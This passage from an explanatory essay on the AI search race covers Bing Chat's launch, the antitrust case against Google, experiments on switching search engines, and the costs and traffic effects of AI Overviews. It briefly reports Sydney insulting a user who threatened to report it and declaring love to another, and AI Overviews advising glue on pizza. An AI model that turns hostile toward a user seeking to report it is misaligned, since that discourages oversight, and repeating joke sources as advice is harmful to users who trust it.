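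Yet Microsoft had already received a complaint about this behaviour. On November 23, 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" when she threatened to report it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the messages were authentic but noted that they resembled the chatbot's messages from February 2023. According to Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, the customer service representative who replied did not seem to know what the user was talking about. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, first wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his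 team had missed some cases.

In 2023 Microsoft described the Indian test as a chat feature "based on earlier models", which made the complaint sound less relevant to the new Bing. In 2026 a New Yorker investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India. Madhyamam, summarising that investigation, reports that the test bypassed OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board and went against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft had denied using GPT-4 there before confirming it. It remains unclear whether the user who complained in November was talking to GPT-4 or to an older model.

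Microsoft had also received warnings from its own staff and from OpenAI. Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Some thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a system that made things up. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "the perils of rushing" the technology into Bing without more training, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report cited by HKCERT.

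### The case that it was a race

Many AI safety researchers concluded that competition had cut testing short at both companies. *Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023) opens with Nadella's remark at the Bing launch, "The race starts today," and argues that safety could become an afterthought. In March more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. The letter, quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, described developers as "locked in an out-of-control race". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused Microsoft of pressing on despite the Indian complaint and forcing Google to abandon its own caution.

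The argument can be put as a simple comparison. Let b be what a company gains from one more month of testing, mostly by avoiding embarrassment and repairs, and let d be the cost of a month's delay when no rival is close. The company keeps testing as long as b is greater than d. A rival about to release a similar product adds a further cost, r, for the customers lost by coming second. The company now keeps testing only if

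b > d + r

If another month of testing is worth $50 million to a company and the delay costs $20 million, the company waits. If it also expects to lose $100 million of business to a rival by waiting, it releases the product with its faults. This calculation leaves out the harm those faults do to other people, unless the harm comes back to the company as lawsuits or lost trust. Each release also increases the business that the next competitor expects to lose by waiting.

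It is unclear how large the advantage of releasing first really was. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, thought it was enormous. In an email seen by The New York Times, he called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about problems the company could fix later. He believed that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run, sometimes with a lead of only a few weeks. In February, Google's Sundar Pichai reminded his staff that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market. Pichai was better placed to know, since Google was not the first search engine. But companies that believe the advantage is large spend less time testing, even if they are mistaken.

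### The defence of early release

Microsoft argued that laboratory testing could not have found these faults and that a limited preview was the responsible way to find them. Nadella had said at the launch that companies had to develop AI "out in the world". After the Sydney conversations, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi told NPR that the company had seen "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. In the first week, 71% of users' ratings of Bing's AI answers were positive. Some Google employees believed that their company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager who had worked on its chatbots, saw benefits in the code red.

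The preview partly worked, because Microsoft found the problem and sharply reduced it within ten days, while most of the public still had no access. Scott's claim is harder to accept, because a user had described the fault eleven weeks before the launch. She was in a trial with real users, which supports Microsoft's case for such trials, though they only help if someone reads the complaints.

The claim that little harm resulted is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Press reports from early 2023 describe shaken reporters and wrong answers, but no injuries or large losses to users. Mehdi's "handful" was the impression of an executive whose company had just missed complaints from India. A thumbs-up rating measures whether a user liked an answer, which may still have been wrong. The test of Bard may overstate the harm, because it showed what the chatbot could write when pushed but not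 whether anyone believed the result. Even if the harm in 2023 was small, those who signed the open letter were worried about what the same habits would do with more powerful systems.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told NPR that a company that tried to anticipate every interaction might take so long that competitors would undercut it, and that where to draw the line was "very unclear". He still thought Microsoft had released Bing Chat irresponsibly, given how many people it would reach.

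### Telling rivalry from an ordinary launch

Companies always watch their competitors, so a launch timed to beat a rival is weak evidence that rivalry drove the decision to release. Rivalry drove it only if the company would have tested for longer had the rival done nothing. In the terms used above, b must be between d and d + r.

Google's case comes close to a before-and-after test of rivalry's effect. Google had refused for years to release LaMDA, but a few months after ChatGPT appeared it released Bard, which ran on a version of the same model. Between the two launches, it lowered its threshold for fairness and shortened its reviews. However, the model had improved, and Google had also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made mistakes. That lesson lowers b, the value of further testing, even without a race. Google gave a similar explanation, saying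 that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing a product and that public excitement had made it willing to release something imperfect. Records showing that Google relaxed its standards only for products that competed with ChatGPT would point to rivalry. If it relaxed them for all its products, it had probably changed its mind about the risk.

The case against Microsoft is less clear. Nadella told every product team to adopt AI in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the margin asymmetry argument gave him an ordinary commercial reason to challenge Google. If Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India before ChatGPT was released, ChatGPT's public success can't explain why Microsoft went around the safety board. The useful evidence would be the launch date Microsoft had planned before November 30, 2022, any tests it dropped to launch sooner, and its reasons for rejecting OpenAI's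 advice to slow down.

In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay and took it offline in less than 24 hours, after users provoked it into posting racist messages. In 2023 it instead kept Bing Chat running, limited the length of conversations and extended it to phones five days later. Bing Chat was far more useful than Tay, which may be enough to explain the decision. Microsoft also had far more to lose by withdrawing it, with Google's Bard only weeks away.

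## 2023 to 2024: Why most Google users did not move to Bing

The new Bing brought Microsoft an early rise in visits but hardly any market share. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that page visits to Bing rose 15.8% in the six weeks after the launch, while visits to Google fell by almost 1%. In March 2023 Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. StatCounter, which estimates market shares from visits to websites that carry its code, put Bing at about 3% of searches worldwide in January 2023, so a 15.8% rise would add only about half a percentage point. Its estimate for Bing was 3.4% that December and about 4% by 2025.

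In the worked example of the margin asymmetry argument, the challenger broke even on its AI answers by winning 0.4% of the leader's queries. Bing's gain over 2023 was roughly that large, so the launch may not have lost Microsoft money on search, though StatCounter's estimates are too rough to confirm this. The gain fell far short of what Nadella had seemed to promise, and he later attributed his remarks that February to "exuberance".

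Microsoft blamed the contracts that made Google the default on most phones and browsers, while Google said people preferred its results. A federal judge and a group of economists examined the question, and their findings partly supported both companies.

### What the companies told the court

The US Justice Department sued Google in 2020, and the trial opened in Washington in September 2023 before Judge Amit Mehta. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but not to protect it by shutting out competitors. The government argued that Google did this by paying Apple, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine.

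Nadella testified for the government on October 2. He described using Google as a habit, saying "you brush your teeth, and you search on Google" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said only a change of default could break the habit, and that Google had trapped Bing in a "vicious cycle". In such a cycle, an engine with few users learns less about which results people want and earns less from advertisers, so it has less money to buy the defaults that would bring it more users. He called the idea that people had a choice "complete bogus", according to *It’s Not the Open Web, It’s the Google Web* (2023), a press release from the American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group that opposes monopolies.

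Under questioning, Nadella denied that AI had caused dramatic shifts in Bing's share and said that downloads of the new Bing app were interesting but not "something you write home about", according to the Associated Press report by Naishadham (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*. On the day of the testimony, Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, contrasted it with Nadella's boasts eight months earlier about making Google dance.

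Nadella had a reason to play down the new Bing. Google's defence was that chatbots such as ChatGPT had made search more competitive, so any success he claimed for Bing would have helped Google. Market share estimates still support his account. Google's lead lawyer, John Schmidtlein, had a better point when he asked about people who switched from Bing to Google on devices where Bing was the default. They had gone against the default to get away from Microsoft's product.

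Apple was the most important partner because Google was the default in the Safari browser on every iPhone. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that there was no "valid alternative" to Google and that nobody else was as good, Fortune (2023) reported. But the next day, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin testified that Apple had never seriously considered Bing and had used it as a "bargaining chip" to get more money out of Google. "Apple is making more money on Bing existing than Bing does," he said, according to Fortune. Nadella said he would have accepted losses of up to $15 billion a year to become Apple's default.

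Cue and Parakhin may both have been telling the truth. If Apple thought Bing was worse, it would have wanted a very large payment to switch, and it could still have used Microsoft's interest to bargain with Google.

Google's Sundar Pichai testified at the end of October and defended the payments, saying they were partly meant to nudge device makers into security upgrades and other improvements (Wiseman, 2023, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai swears under oath*). That may explain some of the payments to Android phone makers, but it can't explain those to Apple, which writes its own software.

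### The ruling of August 2024

On August 5, 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law to keep its monopoly. He found that Google handled 89.2% of general search queries in the United States and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. About half of all American queries reached Google through the browsers and phones that its contracts covered. Google paid $26.3 billion for these placements in 2021, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. It paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, the amount Patel and Ahmad had estimated.

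Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had earned much of its position, but he found the contracts illegal because no competitor could realistically win them. A smaller engine earned less on each query, so it had less to offer Apple. Apple could have built its own search engine, but it had estimated that leaving Google would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, and it took Google's money instead.

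Mehta also rejected Google's argument about AI. He found that language models might change search one day but could not yet replace crawling, indexing and ranking, and had not removed the need for data about what users click. Bing Chat illustrates his reasoning because it based its answers on ordinary searches of Bing's index. He ruled on remedies a year later, in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

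The ruling established that the contracts shut competitors out. It could not show how many people would use Bing without the contracts, because nobody had observed the search market without them.

### Paying people to use Bing

In March and April 2024, the economists Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow, Leon Musolff and Tobias Salz recruited Americans who used Chrome or Microsoft's Edge on a desktop or laptop computer. To find out which search engine each person actually used, they asked everyone to type "potato" into the browser's address bar and report where it took them. Then 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about ten weeks, starting two weeks before the first survey.

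The results come from 1,461 people, excluding those who searched very little, those whose stated search engine did not match their recorded one, and those who left the study early. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users, who made up 96% of this sample, to four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | About 1% throughout |
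| Active choice | Made them choose a default and showed them how to set it | Rose from 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 73% in the two days, 44% after two weeks, 40% after four |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose | 60% in the two weeks, 22% at the end |

The active choice group's results weaken the simplest version of Microsoft's complaint. When Google users in this group had to pick a search engine, with instructions on the screen, only 1.2% moved to Bing. Removing the effort of changing a default did almost nothing for Bing. It helped Google a little, because 14% of the Bing users who faced the same choice moved to Google. Some of them had probably been using Bing because it came with Edge.

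People who were paid to try Bing behaved very differently. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted. When the two weeks ended, they had to choose again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. They faced the same choice as the active choice group, except that they had used Bing for two weeks. In a survey of people who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

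Bing users who were paid to try Google learned much less, apparently because they already knew it. Afterwards they made 16% of their searches on Google, about the same as the 18% among Bing users who only had to choose a search engine. This comparison is weak because it involves only 65 people.

People in the default change group were not asked to choose again. Among those who took the $10, Bing's share was 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and another 42% had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble. A payment for two days thus moved a large group of people for at least two months, which helps explain why Google spends billions of dollars a year on defaults.

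Offering participants $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share of searches to 31%. Offering $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it to 74%. Many people therefore hardly cared which engine they used, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25. Before the experiment, 61% of participants rated Google "a lot better" than Bing, and 1.3% rated Bing "a lot better" than Google.

### What the Google users thought of Bing's AI

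The experiment took place a year after Microsoft had put a language model into Bing, so it also tested whether people had noticed the change. Participants compared the two engines on several points, using a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Google users rated AI chat −0.34 on average, so after a year of publicity they slightly favored Google in the one area where Bing had moved first.

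After two weeks of use, Google users who had accepted $10 and seen the normal version of Bing rated its AI chat 0.64 points higher, at about 0.3. AI chat was the only aspect of search itself on which their preference switched from Google to Bing. They already preferred Bing's rewards programme, which pays up to $10 a month. Their rating of overall quality also improved, from −1.43 to about −0.9, but Google remained well ahead.

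People who already used Bing rated its AI chat much higher, at 1.0, but when asked why they used Bing, 29% mentioned AI and 66% mentioned the rewards. Members of a paid survey panel probably care more about rewards than most people do, so the gap may be smaller among the general public.

The experiment also tested how much link quality mattered. For half of the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, so that the worst came first. Clicks on the top link fell by 15 percentage points and users rated Bing lower. Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, and the margin of error included both no effect and a drop of 9 points. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues quote a passage from Mehta's ruling about internal experiments in which Google found that a significant loss of quality in its own search engine would not cost it much revenue.

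If few people leave when search results get worse, improving them probably won't attract many users either, which is a serious problem for Microsoft because it hoped to win users with a better product. However, the experiment did not vary the quality of the AI answers, which people may care about more than the order of links.

### Separating preference from inertia

Why did so few people use Bing? They might have preferred Google, they might have had the wrong idea of Bing, or they might never have thought about it. Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate these causes. For people whose default is Google, it comes down to

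Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their default search engine, which the researchers estimate at 34%. S is the fraction who would pick Bing if they reconsidered, given what they believe about it. The model also includes a cost of switching, which the researchers estimate at less than one cent when spread over time.

If all Chrome users had to choose a search engine with their current knowledge of Bing, 2.7% would pick Bing. If they had all used Bing for two weeks first, 18% would. But a third of them never reconsider their choice, so even perfect knowledge of Bing's quality would raise its share on Chrome only to about 12% (0.66 × 18%).

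The researchers then adjusted the mix of browsers to match American desktop users and simulated several changes. They measured the benefit to users as the dollar amount that would make them equally well off.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Bing's share | Benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 11.1% | – |
| Everyone has to choose, with today's beliefs | 89.1% | 10.9% | $5.47 |
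| Everyone knows how good both engines are, but inertia remains | 79.7% | 20.3% | $0.32 |
| Everyone knows and everyone chooses | 75.8% | 24.2% | $5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then everyone chooses | 74.1% | 25.9% | $0.06 |

Removing all the obstacles would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24% and still leave Google with three quarters of the market. By this estimate, preference accounts for most of Google's lead on American desktops, and ignorance of Bing is a bigger obstacle than inertia. An earlier version of the study, which Allcott and colleagues published in January 2025, put Bing's share without obstacles at 26%.

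Teaching everyone how good Bing is would move 9% of the market but would be worth only 32 cents a year to the average user (last column), because the people who would switch are nearly indifferent between the two engines. Nearly all of the $5.47 gain from making everyone choose an engine would go to Edge users, some of whom would move to Google. A typical Chrome user would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after having tried it. This complicates Microsoft's case, because most Google users lost only a little by not knowing Bing.

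### Whether Google's data would have made Bing better

Nadella's "vicious cycle" depends on how much a search engine improves when more people use it. Each search improves the engine a little, because users click on the results they find useful. Mehta thought this effect mattered a great deal. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

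Microsoft gave Allcott and colleagues access to Bing's search logs. They identified 43,991 search terms that nobody had typed into Bing in the year to January 2022. Over the next year, they tracked whether users clicked the top result more often as searches for each term accumulated.

The researchers used only the changes in clicks that followed when Bing put a different page at the top. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because the people who search for a term change over time. The first people to look up a news event may want to read about it, for example, while later ones may only want the date and click on nothing. The researchers assumed that extra data affects clicks only by changing the ranking.

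They found that each doubling of searches adds roughly half a percentage point to the share of searches in which users click on the top result. An engine that gains its first thousand searches for a term therefore improves about as much as one that goes from a thousand to a million. If Bing had the data from both engines' users, it would have about nine times as much as it has now, a little over three doublings, and users would click on the top result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%. In the simulation, sharing the data left Google's market share unchanged to the nearest tenth of a point, because the improvement was small and most people would never see it.

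Other studies have found different returns to search data. He and colleagues (2017) found that increasing searches for a term from 300 to 1,900 raised clicks by about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the new estimate. If returns were larger by the same ratio at every search volume, Google's data would raise Bing's clicks by about 1.7 points instead of 1.3. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found smaller gains of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the five-thousandth, compared with 6.1 in the new estimate.

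Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion closer to Mehta's in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* They found that a small engine could match Google on common searches but fell behind on rare ones, and recommended that regulators make search engines share their data. Many searches are rare. On Bing, 38.7% are for terms that users type fewer than 100 times a year.

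These results conflict less than they seem to. Google's data could make a visible difference to an engine much smaller than Bing, or to the answer for an unusual query, and still leave the average Bing user unable to tell. The estimate from Bing's logs also extrapolates from new search terms to very common ones. The logs end in January 2023, a month before the new Bing came out, so they contain no evidence about how much user data helps a system that writes its own answers. Allcott and colleagues describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest.

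### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment covered only desktop computers because the researchers could not run parts of it on phones, where Google's share is highest and changing the default may take more effort. StatCounter estimates that desktops produced 55% of web traffic in 2023. The volunteers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult. The conclusions held when the researchers reweighted the results for age, income and education. But the volunteers may also have been more willing than most people to change their habits for $10, and reweighting could not correct for that.

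All five economists thank Microsoft for the Bing data. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Each company can find support in the results, since Google can cite the 1.2% and the data-sharing result and Microsoft can cite the 33%. The researchers registered their plan for the main analysis before collecting any data, which limited their freedom to pick the results they liked.

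### What this meant for the new Bing

Users mostly discovered Bing's improvements only after switching to it, so the improvements did less to attract them than a challenger would normally hope. When Microsoft improved Bing in February 2023, it had to rely on news coverage to reach everyone beyond the 3% who already used it. That coverage soon included reports of Bing's chatbot, Sydney, declaring love to a user. A waiting list also kept out many curious people in the first weeks, when interest was greatest.

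To break even, Microsoft would have to win 0.4% of Google's queries. Because only a third of those who try Bing stay, that means getting about 1.2% of Google's users to make Bing their main search engine for two weeks. If phone users can't easily switch, the figure is about 2% of Google's desktop users. These shares are small, but they count people who search on Bing every day for two weeks. The experiment provides no evidence about people who only open Bing once to chat with it.

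Microsoft could have paid people to try Bing. If it offered 100 Google users $10 each, about 58 would accept, at a cost of $580, and 19 of them would stay. Roughly two of those 19 would have switched without payment if they had been made to choose a search engine, so Microsoft would gain 17 users for about $34 each. Participants made about 11 searches a day, or 4,000 a year, so at 3 cents a query each new user would bring in $120 a year. The offer would pay for itself within a few months, even without counting the higher value of American users to advertisers.

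A permanent payment looks much worse. In the simulation, paying every Bing user an extra $10 every two weeks would cut Google's share to about 52%, but it would cost Microsoft $260 a year per user, more than twice that $120.

The calculation for a single payment probably makes it look better for Microsoft than it would be. The experiment followed people for only six weeks after the payment ended and guided them through the settings step by step. A public offer would attract people who opened several accounts to collect the money more than once. Google could also make its own offer to win users back, and it had far more money to spend on them.

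Microsoft also had limited time. The people who came to prefer Bing's AI chat in April 2024 did so a few weeks before Google put AI answers on its main results page for all American users.

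## 2024 to 2025: Google adds AI answers and cuts their cost

Google waited 15 months after the Bing launch before showing AI answers to every American user. In May 2023 it announced a trial called the Search Generative Experience, which put a written summary above the ordinary results for people who signed up. By November Google had opened the trial in more than 120 countries, but users still had to sign up.

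Waiting was probably cheaper for Google. In the worked example of the margin asymmetry argument, the leader should respond at a 10% loss, and Bing's gain in 2023 was far smaller than that.

### From glue on pizza to two billion users

In mid-May 2024 Google renamed the summaries AI Overviews and turned them on for everyone in the United States. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains that a version of Google's Gemini model made for search writes them, together with the ranking software behind the ordinary results. This is grounding, as in Bing, but Google's users saw an AI Overview the next time they asked a suitable question, without having to go to a different search engine to try it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could avoid the summaries only one search at a time, by adding "-AI" to the query or opening a tab that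 shows just links.

Within days, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. Someone who asked why cheese wouldn't stick to a pizza was advised to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce, which came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another answer recommended eating at least one small rock a day, a line from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Both mistakes came from grounding, because the search software found a page that matched the question and the model summarised it without recognising the joke. Hardly any serious website discusses how many rocks to eat, so the satire was the best match.

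Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote at the end of May that the company had made more than a dozen changes. It used less satire and fewer forum posts as sources, and it stopped showing AI Overviews for some queries, including nonsensical ones. She said that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an AI Overview had produced an answer that broke Google's content policies, but a wrong answer doesn't necessarily break a policy. Like Microsoft with Sydney, Google kept the product running and narrowed its use. BrightEdge, a search marketing company, estimated that AI Overviews appeared on only about 7% of queries by the end of June 2024.

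Google then expanded AI Overviews again. Fortune (2025) reported that the Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches its panel made in March 2025. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries. A month later, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on 42% of the searches that a group of Americans made on their own computers. These samples differ too much to show a precise trend, but the increase is large. In October 2024, Google added AI Overviews in more than 100 countries and expected them to reach 1 billion people each month (Google, 2024). Tom's Guide's *Tired of Google's AI Overviews?* gives a later figure of over 2 billion.

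In 2025 Google added AI Mode, a separate page where users hold a conversation with Gemini. AI Mode splits a question into several searches, runs them at the same time and writes an answer longer than an AI Overview. It opened to all American users in May. By October it worked in 40 languages and had over 75 million daily users, according to Google (2025). In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and that Google had joined it with AI Overviews into one search experience. The combined product was roughly what the Bing team built in 2023, a results page with a written answer on top and a conversation one click away.

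### How an answer becomes cheaper

The amount that AI answers add to the cost of an average query is

added cost = s × (1 − h) × w × p

Here s is the share of queries that get an AI answer, as in the margin asymmetry argument. The other terms make up c, the cost of one answer. The share of answers the company has stored and can reuse is h, the computing work needed to write a new answer is w, and the price of a unit of computing is p. Savings on each term multiply.

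A company can lower s by not generating answers for queries that don't need them. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview on 94.6% of complex questions that ask for an explanation, but on only 17.4% of product searches taken from Amazon and 8.1% of searches for trending topics, where the risk of error is high. Google says it shows AI Overviews where they add something to the ordinary results and where it is confident of their quality, but it does not publish its rules. Whatever Google's reasons, the rules save money and mostly keep AI Overviews off searches by people who are about to buy something.

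Caching, or storing answers for reuse, raises h. If a thousand people ask how long to boil an egg, the model can write the answer once. Caching works badly for rare questions, which are a large part of search, and for questions whose answers change by the hour. Grossman and colleagues also found that, when they ran the same query twice, AI Overviews changed more than ordinary results did, which suggests that Google writes many answers afresh. Even when the model writes a new answer, software can reuse part of the work, such as the model's processing of the instructions it receives with every query.

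The most direct way to reduce w is to use a smaller model. In a method called distillation, engineers train a small model to imitate the probabilities that a large model gives to every possible next word. This teaches the small model more than the single word that appeared in the training text would. The company runs the large model during training and uses the small one to answer users. Google said in May 2024 that it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Grossman and colleagues describe the model behind AI Overviews as a lightweight one of the same kind.

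Better software reduces w further by processing many users' requests in one batch, which leaves chips idle less often, or by storing the model's parameters with fewer digits. Google's researchers have also described using speculative decoding in AI Overviews. A small model drafts several tokens, and the larger model checks them in a single pass. If the larger model accepts the draft, the answer appears several tokens at a time.

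Custom chips reduce p because Google doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin on its TPUs. The eighth generation includes a chip for running trained models, with 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, according to Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Generating the same answer on that chip would cost about 44% less.

The table shows how ordinary improvements can together cut the cost per answer by 90%. The numbers are illustrative and start from the 0.4 cents in the worked example.

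| Change | Assumption | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A large model writes every answer | 0.40 cents |
| Caching | One answer in five comes from storage | 0.32 cents |
| Smaller model | It needs 40% of the computing work | 0.13 cents |
| Better software | Each chip writes twice as many answers | 0.06 cents |
| Newer chips | They do 60% more work per dollar | 0.04 cents |

### What Google reported, and the 2023 estimates revisited

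In April 2024 Google told investors that the machine cost of an AI answer in search had fallen 80% since the trial began. In October it said the cost had fallen by more than 90% in 18 months. The cost had therefore halved in about six months, while Google was opening the feature to the public. Google had also doubled the size of the model over the 18 months. A model twice as large usually takes about twice the computing, so the cost might have fallen by 95% if the size had stayed the same.

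In April 2026 Google said it had cut the cost of "core AI responses" by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. Three months later Pichai said an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch, but gave no percentage.

Google has never published what an answer costs in cents. The 90% cut is measured from the 2023 trial version, which may have been much more expensive to run than analysts assumed. The 30% cut is measured from the move to Gemini 3. If the new model at first doubled the cost of an answer, each answer still cost 40% more after the cut than before the move. Machine costs also leave out training and salaries. Most importantly, both cuts are per answer. If an answer costs a tenth as much but Google writes seven times as many, which is roughly the increase from 7% of queries to half of them, the total cost falls by only 30%.

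Subject to those cautions, the next table applies both cost cuts to the 2023 estimates. It assumes that half of all queries get an AI answer, which is above the 10–20% UBS had expected but close to what happened.

| Estimate from 2023 | Queries a year | Yearly cost at 2023 prices | After a 90% cut | After a further 30% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 0.4 cents per answer | 3 trillion | $6 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
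| Morgan Stanley, 0.36 cents | 5 trillion | $9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Hennessy's tenfold figure, 1.8 cents | 5 trillion | $45 billion | $4.5 billion | $3.2 billion |

According to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), search revenue was $56.6 billion in that quarter. Even the highest estimate in the table would have fallen from the equivalent of about ten weeks of search revenue to about five days. Google Services' operating margin was 38.5%, up from 34% in 2022, even though the quarter included a $3.5 billion European fine.

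In the worked example, matching the challenger is now profitable once 1% of the leader's queries are at risk, or 0.7% after the further cut, instead of 10%. By late 2024 Microsoft's advantage had mostly gone. AI Mode is the main reason for doubt, because it writes longer answers and runs several searches for each. Its users also type queries about three times as long as traditional ones, Pichai said, as reported in Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

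### Advertisements in the answers

Google began placing ads inside AI Overviews on American phones in October 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) notes that Google had extended the ads to other devices and more countries by late 2025. Google's software picks ads from businesses' existing campaigns to suit both the query and the text of the answer, and advertisers don't buy these places separately. Someone who asks how to get grass stains out of jeans might read a few tips and then see a row of stain removers labeled as sponsored. The old results page might have shown no ads for that question, so some of these ads could bring in new revenue.

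Google said little about what the ads earned. In October 2024 it told investors that they were "performing well". Early in 2025 Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, said that searches with AI Overviews made money at about the same rate as those without. He did not give the figures or say whether Google had compared the same queries with and without an AI answer. In October 2025 he promoted AI Max, a tool that matches ads to queries beyond the search terms an advertiser has chosen, and said it had "unlocked billions of net new queries". The advertisers had not reached these queries before, but that is not evidence that people searched more. Google did not say that AI Mode made money at the same rate as other searches. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google named AI Mode's lower ad earnings as one reason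 for slower growth in search revenue.

An experiment by Agarwal and Sen supports Schindler's claim about AI Overviews. They found 0.02 ad clicks per search whether or not people saw the AI answer, and so no sign of Arrow's replacement effect, though they warn that their measurement of ad clicks is imprecise. In the harsher version of the worked example, each AI answer lost a fifth of an average query's profit. The same proportional fall in ad clicks would be 0.004 per search, which would be easy to miss. Ad clicks were more than twice as common on queries that didn't trigger an AI Overview, so Google was mostly adding answers where it had little advertising revenue to lose.

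### What AI Overviews do to clicks on websites

Websites lose visits when users read Google's answer and don't click through. Even before AI, many searches ended without a click because Google showed information such as the weather or a football score itself. Similarweb estimated that the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By early 2026, up to 68% of all American Google searches ended without a visit to another public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Neither figure measures how much of this AI caused.

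*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a more direct comparison, from Pew's panel of 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in 1% of those visits. But Google chooses which queries get an AI Overview, and people may click less on those queries anyway.

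Agarwal and Sen removed this problem by hiding AI Overviews at random. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as normal, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

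Searches that triggered an AI Overview led to an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites when the extension hid the Overview and 0.38 when people saw it, a fall of 38%. The share of these searches with no click to an outside website rose from 54% to 72%. On all other queries the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the AI Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% in a revised version.

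Their data show that the simpler comparison was roughly accurate. With AI Overviews hidden, people clicked almost as often on queries that would have had one (0.61 clicks) as on the others (0.66), so Google's choice of queries explains little of the gap. Since 42% of queries triggered an AI Overview, the feature cut total clicks from Google to outside websites by about 15% in this sample.

The loss came entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The first few links below them lost the most. AI Overviews placed lower on the page made no difference. Citations inside the answers produced only about 8% of clicks.

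Removing the AI answers for two weeks did not measurably reduce people's satisfaction with Google or how much they searched. This weakens a premise of the margin asymmetry argument, that a search engine without AI answers will lose queries. But the participants all already preferred Google, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would have switched to ChatGPT over a year or two.

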